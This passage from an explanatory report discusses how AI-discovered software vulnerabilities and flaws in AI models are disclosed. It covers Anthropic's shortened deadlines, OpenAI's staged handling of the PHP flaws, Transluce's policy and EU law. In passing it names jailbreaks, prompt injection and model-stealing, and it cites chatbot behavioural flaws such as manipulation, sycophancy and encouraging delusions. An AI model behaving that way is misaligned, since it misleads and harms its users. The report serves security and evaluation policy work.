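| Publishing any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Going to a coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publishing full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishing a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

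Anthropic says the older waiting periods were based on the assumptions that people write fixes at human speed and that two finders seldom come across the same bug. Models can now help write fixes, and Anthropic says other people are rediscovering bugs more often, though it gives no figure. In the toy calculation, cutting the embargo from 90 days to 30 lowers the attacker's chance of finding the bug during the embargo from 60 per cent to 26 per cent.

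Under Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a vendor that is making progress can ask for another 14 days, or another 7 if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. It generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

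Under one clause, when a finding reflects a pattern that affects many projects, Anthropic aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the necessary information and support before publishing. This approach would suit the unsafe code copied between AI servers, but the clause sets no time limit and describes an aim rather than a promise.

Anthropic's own figures give little evidence that fixes have sped up. Its public dashboard shows that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and patched 629, about one in eight of those reported. That share will rise because patches take time. Some of the reports may also be wrong, since Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of them without an outside check. Even so, AI seems to be finding bugs much faster than maintainers can fix them, so shorter deadlines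 may lead Anthropic to publish more unpatched flaws. To reduce the burden on maintainers, Anthropic says it will send a suggested patch where possible and agree on a pace before sending one project many reports.

Anthropic has also been slow to enforce its deadlines. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication and 168 more that were due to reach it within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious findings were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days. Vendors have less reason to hurry if they expect no consequences for missing a deadline.

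Other finders still allow more time. Trail of Bits, which found the leak in graphics chips, publishes after 90 days if a vendor has neither fixed the flaw nor proposed another timetable. It may use an outside coordinator when several vendors are affected.

### OpenAI's staged disclosure of the PHP flaws

OpenAI's outbound policy has no fixed deadline, but it lets OpenAI tell coordinators and government agencies about a case without the vendor's consent. Those organizations might then warn others, even if the vendor wants silence.

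In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a more detailed process for flaws that affect many products. It was based on two months of work on two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites by some estimates. The flaws could let attackers run their own code on those sites. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the bug, then build and test a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for related bugs.
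2. Organisations that need a head start receive a warning. A distributor might adapt the fix for older versions, while a security company might write filters that block attacks.
3. Responders inform governments. For PHP, they told the White House and CISA, among others.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

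How early an organisation is told about a flaw depends on its role in protecting others, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Maintainers have the final say. Each organisation gets only what it needs for its job, which may be a working exploit or signs of an attack to look for in its network logs. The parties reconsider the timetable if attackers start using the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it or if slow repairs put users at greater risk.

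Some other recent disclosures lacked this second stage. Red Hat, which distributes a version of Linux, complained that the finders of a Linux flaw called Copy Fail had told the developers of Linux's core but not the companies that build systems from it. Those companies had to prepare their updates after the flaw was public. Somebody leaked another Linux flaw, Dirty Frag, and its finder then had to publish before patches existed.

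The PHP embargo lasted about two months but broke down just before the patches were ready, according to *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026). On 21 October companies around the world rushed to patch their sites, and many had already taken them offline as a precaution. Every stage of disclosure adds people who could leak the flaw, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and others how to balance early warning against that risk.

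The case is also an example of rediscovery. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI credits another firm, Wiz, with independently finding both flaws. Since two defenders found the same bug, an attacker might have found it too.

### Has secrecy lost its value?

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, thinks confidentiality matters much less than it used to. Maintainers can ignore most feedback, but they have traditionally felt obliged to answer vulnerability reports. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Valsorda explains this as an exchange in which the finder offered a rare insight and kept it private until a fix was ready, and the maintainers answered promptly and gave credit in return.

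Valsorda argues that AI has undermined what a finder offers, which is a rare insight and a promise to keep it secret. Maintainers and attackers can now run the same models and find much the same bugs. The hard part is deciding which of the many possible bugs are real, and he thinks a stranger's report helps with this about as much as a model's raw output does. He would rather maintainers spent their time sorting findings, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones. He concedes that not everyone can use the best models, but he expects open-weight models to catch up within one to three months.

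There is good evidence that finding bugs has become cheap. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single automated run had found 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take control of a machine, and had written a patch for each. The computing cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. However, OpenAI used its specialised cybersecurity model, which not every attacker can get.

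In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a mailing list for open-source security, Bachmeyer (2026) proposed refusing embargoes for flaws found with language models if secrecy slows the repair. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote in the same discussion that independent groups using these models were reporting the same flaws while the flaws were still under embargo.

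Others defend private reporting. One participant quoted by Bachmeyer argued that it lets maintainers work more at their own pace, while publicity adds pressure and helps attackers. Red Hat's Emily Fox also defended it in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026), arguing that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process based on human judgment and trust.

Space Rogue wrote the most heated defence of embargoes, *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (2026), just after seeing one fail. He writes that his employer, the security company Semgrep, had less than a day's notice of a serious flaw, and its staff used the time to add protections and write to customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. Space Rogue admits that vendors often delay and that coordinating dozens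 of organisations is messy, but argues that companies remember who can't keep a secret.

Part of Valsorda's argument supports embargoes. He thinks attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in telling real bugs from false ones. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities by November, and outside firms had checked only 6,376. An attacker with a list like that doesn't know which bugs to try first, and an advisory would point to one worth attacking. It is therefore still worth keeping a bug secret for a while, even if some attackers could discover it, especially if slower vendors will have a fix within days or weeks.

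Valsorda's advice would also make shared flaws harder to handle. A maintainer can use a model to search their own code, but may not know that a competitor has just found that a pattern they both use is dangerous. If maintainers stop reading outside reports, they won't see the competitor's warning. Valsorda partly allows for this, since he thinks reports from people the maintainers already trust can still help. Vendors who expect to share flaws would therefore benefit from getting to know one another's security teams beforehand.

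### Deadlines for flaws in models

Anthropic's new policy covers software, so its 30-day and 45-day deadlines don't apply when an Anthropic researcher finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model. Whether similar deadlines would make sense for jailbreaks depends on which of the policy's reasons for its deadlines also apply to them.

Different people probably find the same flaws in AI systems independently. Two teams separately found how to steal part of a model through OpenAI's API, and several people noticed ChatGPT's odd response to repetition before anyone reported it. Many people try to jailbreak chatbots for fun. Attackers can't search a hosted model's private code and weights as easily as open-source software, but they can automate attempts to jailbreak it, unless the vendor notices and blocks the attempts.

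The argument from faster fixes applies less well to AI systems. Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks of Amazon's jailbreak report, so 30 days may be enough for a vendor that hosts its own model and can block a particular technique. A 30-day wait would achieve little for memorised text, which some production systems still produced after 90 days. If nobody can fix a flaw, the parties have to decide which mitigations are worth waiting for before they publish.

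Users of a hosted model don't need a pause between the patch and the full details, because they have nothing to install once the vendor has changed the model. The pause would still help a second vendor with the same flaw, or a business that runs an open-weight model and has to add its own filter. The natural equivalent of OpenAI's early warning to distributors is a warning, before publication, to companies that host the model or build products on it.

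### Transluce's policy for evaluators

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, divides flaws in the systems themselves into two categories in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026).

A security vulnerability is reproducible and widely considered undesirable, attackers could soon use it to cause concrete harm, and it has a specific, feasible fix. These vulnerabilities include ordinary security flaws and the most serious failures of a model's safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the flaw.

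Behavioural flaws include most other problems with what a model says or does, such as manipulation, hate speech and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer in advance. It considers whether a fix is possible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. If a chatbot encourages users' delusions, for example, an embargo would mostly protect the developer's reputation, because attackers gain little from reading about the flaw, while users who learn of it can switch to a safer product.

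The boundary is not entirely clear, because a strict reading of the third condition would leave out some of the most dangerous flaws. No developer can fix every universal jailbreak, and prompt injection as a class has no known fix. Transluce still lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, so it presumably counts a mitigation as a fix. It may also withhold details that would mainly help attackers, such as instructions for making a biological weapon, especially if nobody can patch the system.

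When Transluce reasonably believes that a security vulnerability also affects other systems, the policy allows it to tell the developers of those systems and the platforms that host them. It can therefore warn Birch about Alder's flaw without first proving that Birch has it. The policy doesn't require this warning, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it. In November 2026 Transluce began assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company under rules that include publication and disclosure periods, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

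Developers that offer no safe harbour, or have a record of retaliating against researchers, may get no advance notice, so developers have a practical reason to protect good-faith testers.

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard of minimum conditions for independent AI evaluations. Under Requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover during these evaluations. As Transluce describes it, the requirement is to have a policy, so two evaluators could presumably comply with different deadlines.

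| Finder | Usual time before publication | Provision for other affected vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 2027 | 30 or 45 days | Aims to notify all of them first when a pattern affects many projects |
| OpenAI | No fixed period | May tell coordinators and agencies without the vendor's consent |
| Trail of Bits | 90 days | May ask a coordinator for help |
| Transluce | Up to 60 days for security vulnerabilities; case by case for behavioural flaws | May tell other developers and hosting platforms |

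### What EU law requires

These policies are voluntary, but the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding on manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU. Cedar's assistant is the kind of product it covers because customers install it. It is less clear whether the act covers a chatbot that people only use on a website.

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Act has required manufacturers to report a vulnerability in their product once they learn that attackers are exploiting it. The report goes to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines, which would apply to Cedar like this if it learned on 20 March that attackers were using the image leak against its customers:

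| Deadline | What Cedar must send | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the attacks | Early warning | 21 March |
| 72 hours after learning of them | Full notification | 23 March |
| 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Final report | 16 May, if Cedar releases its update on 2 May |

Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month.

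The duty covers old products, even those the manufacturer no longer supports, but companies don't have to search them for flaws, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. It doesn't cover routine bugs or vulnerabilities patched before anyone exploits them, as TechTarget explains. If Alder fixed the leak before an attack, it wouldn't have to report the flaw, but it could do so voluntarily.

A second duty, in Article 13, is closer to coordinated disclosure. A manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, including an open-source project, even if attackers aren't using the vulnerability. This duty starts later, on 11 December 2027, when most of the Act begins to apply (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

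Article 13 should help when a flaw passes down a supply chain. A computer maker that found a leak in a graphics chip would have to tell the chip's manufacturer, which could then repair it for all its customers. But the duty doesn't extend to another chip maker whose chips have the same leak, and it is poorly suited to copied code like that in the AI servers.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires reports about risks and serious incidents. Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must inform national authorities once it learns that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system has not harmed anyone. Article 73 also requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models that the law considers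 a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as a death, major disruption to critical infrastructure or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause harm would not count, though a provider might have to report it under Article 20 if it made a high-risk system dangerous.

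### Whether anyone must tell a competitor

| Duty | What triggers it | Who must be told | Does a competitor with the same flaw have to be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Attackers exploit a vulnerability in the product | National response team, ENISA and affected users | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13, from December 2027 | The manufacturer identifies a vulnerability in a component | The component's maker or maintainer | Only if the competitor makes or maintains that component |
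| AI Act, Article 20 | The provider learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | National authorities | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | National authorities | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |

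None of these duties would require Alder to warn Birch about the image leak, because each company wrote its own faulty code. An authority that received a report from Cedar might warn the other two, but only after attackers had started using the flaw.

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, although they may wait until users have had a chance to update. This might help Birch indirectly, because if the Act covered Alder's product, Alder could no longer fix the leak without disclosing it. But Birch would learn about the leak at the same time as attackers, as Google did when Aqua Security published the bucket-naming flaw in AWS.

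Where the law sets no rule, a contract can still prevent a company from warning others. Companies in Anthropic's Project Glasswing originally had to keep what they found with its Mythos model inside the programme. Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026, and Quartz (2026) reports that partners may now share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible-disclosure norms. Each partner decides whether to share.
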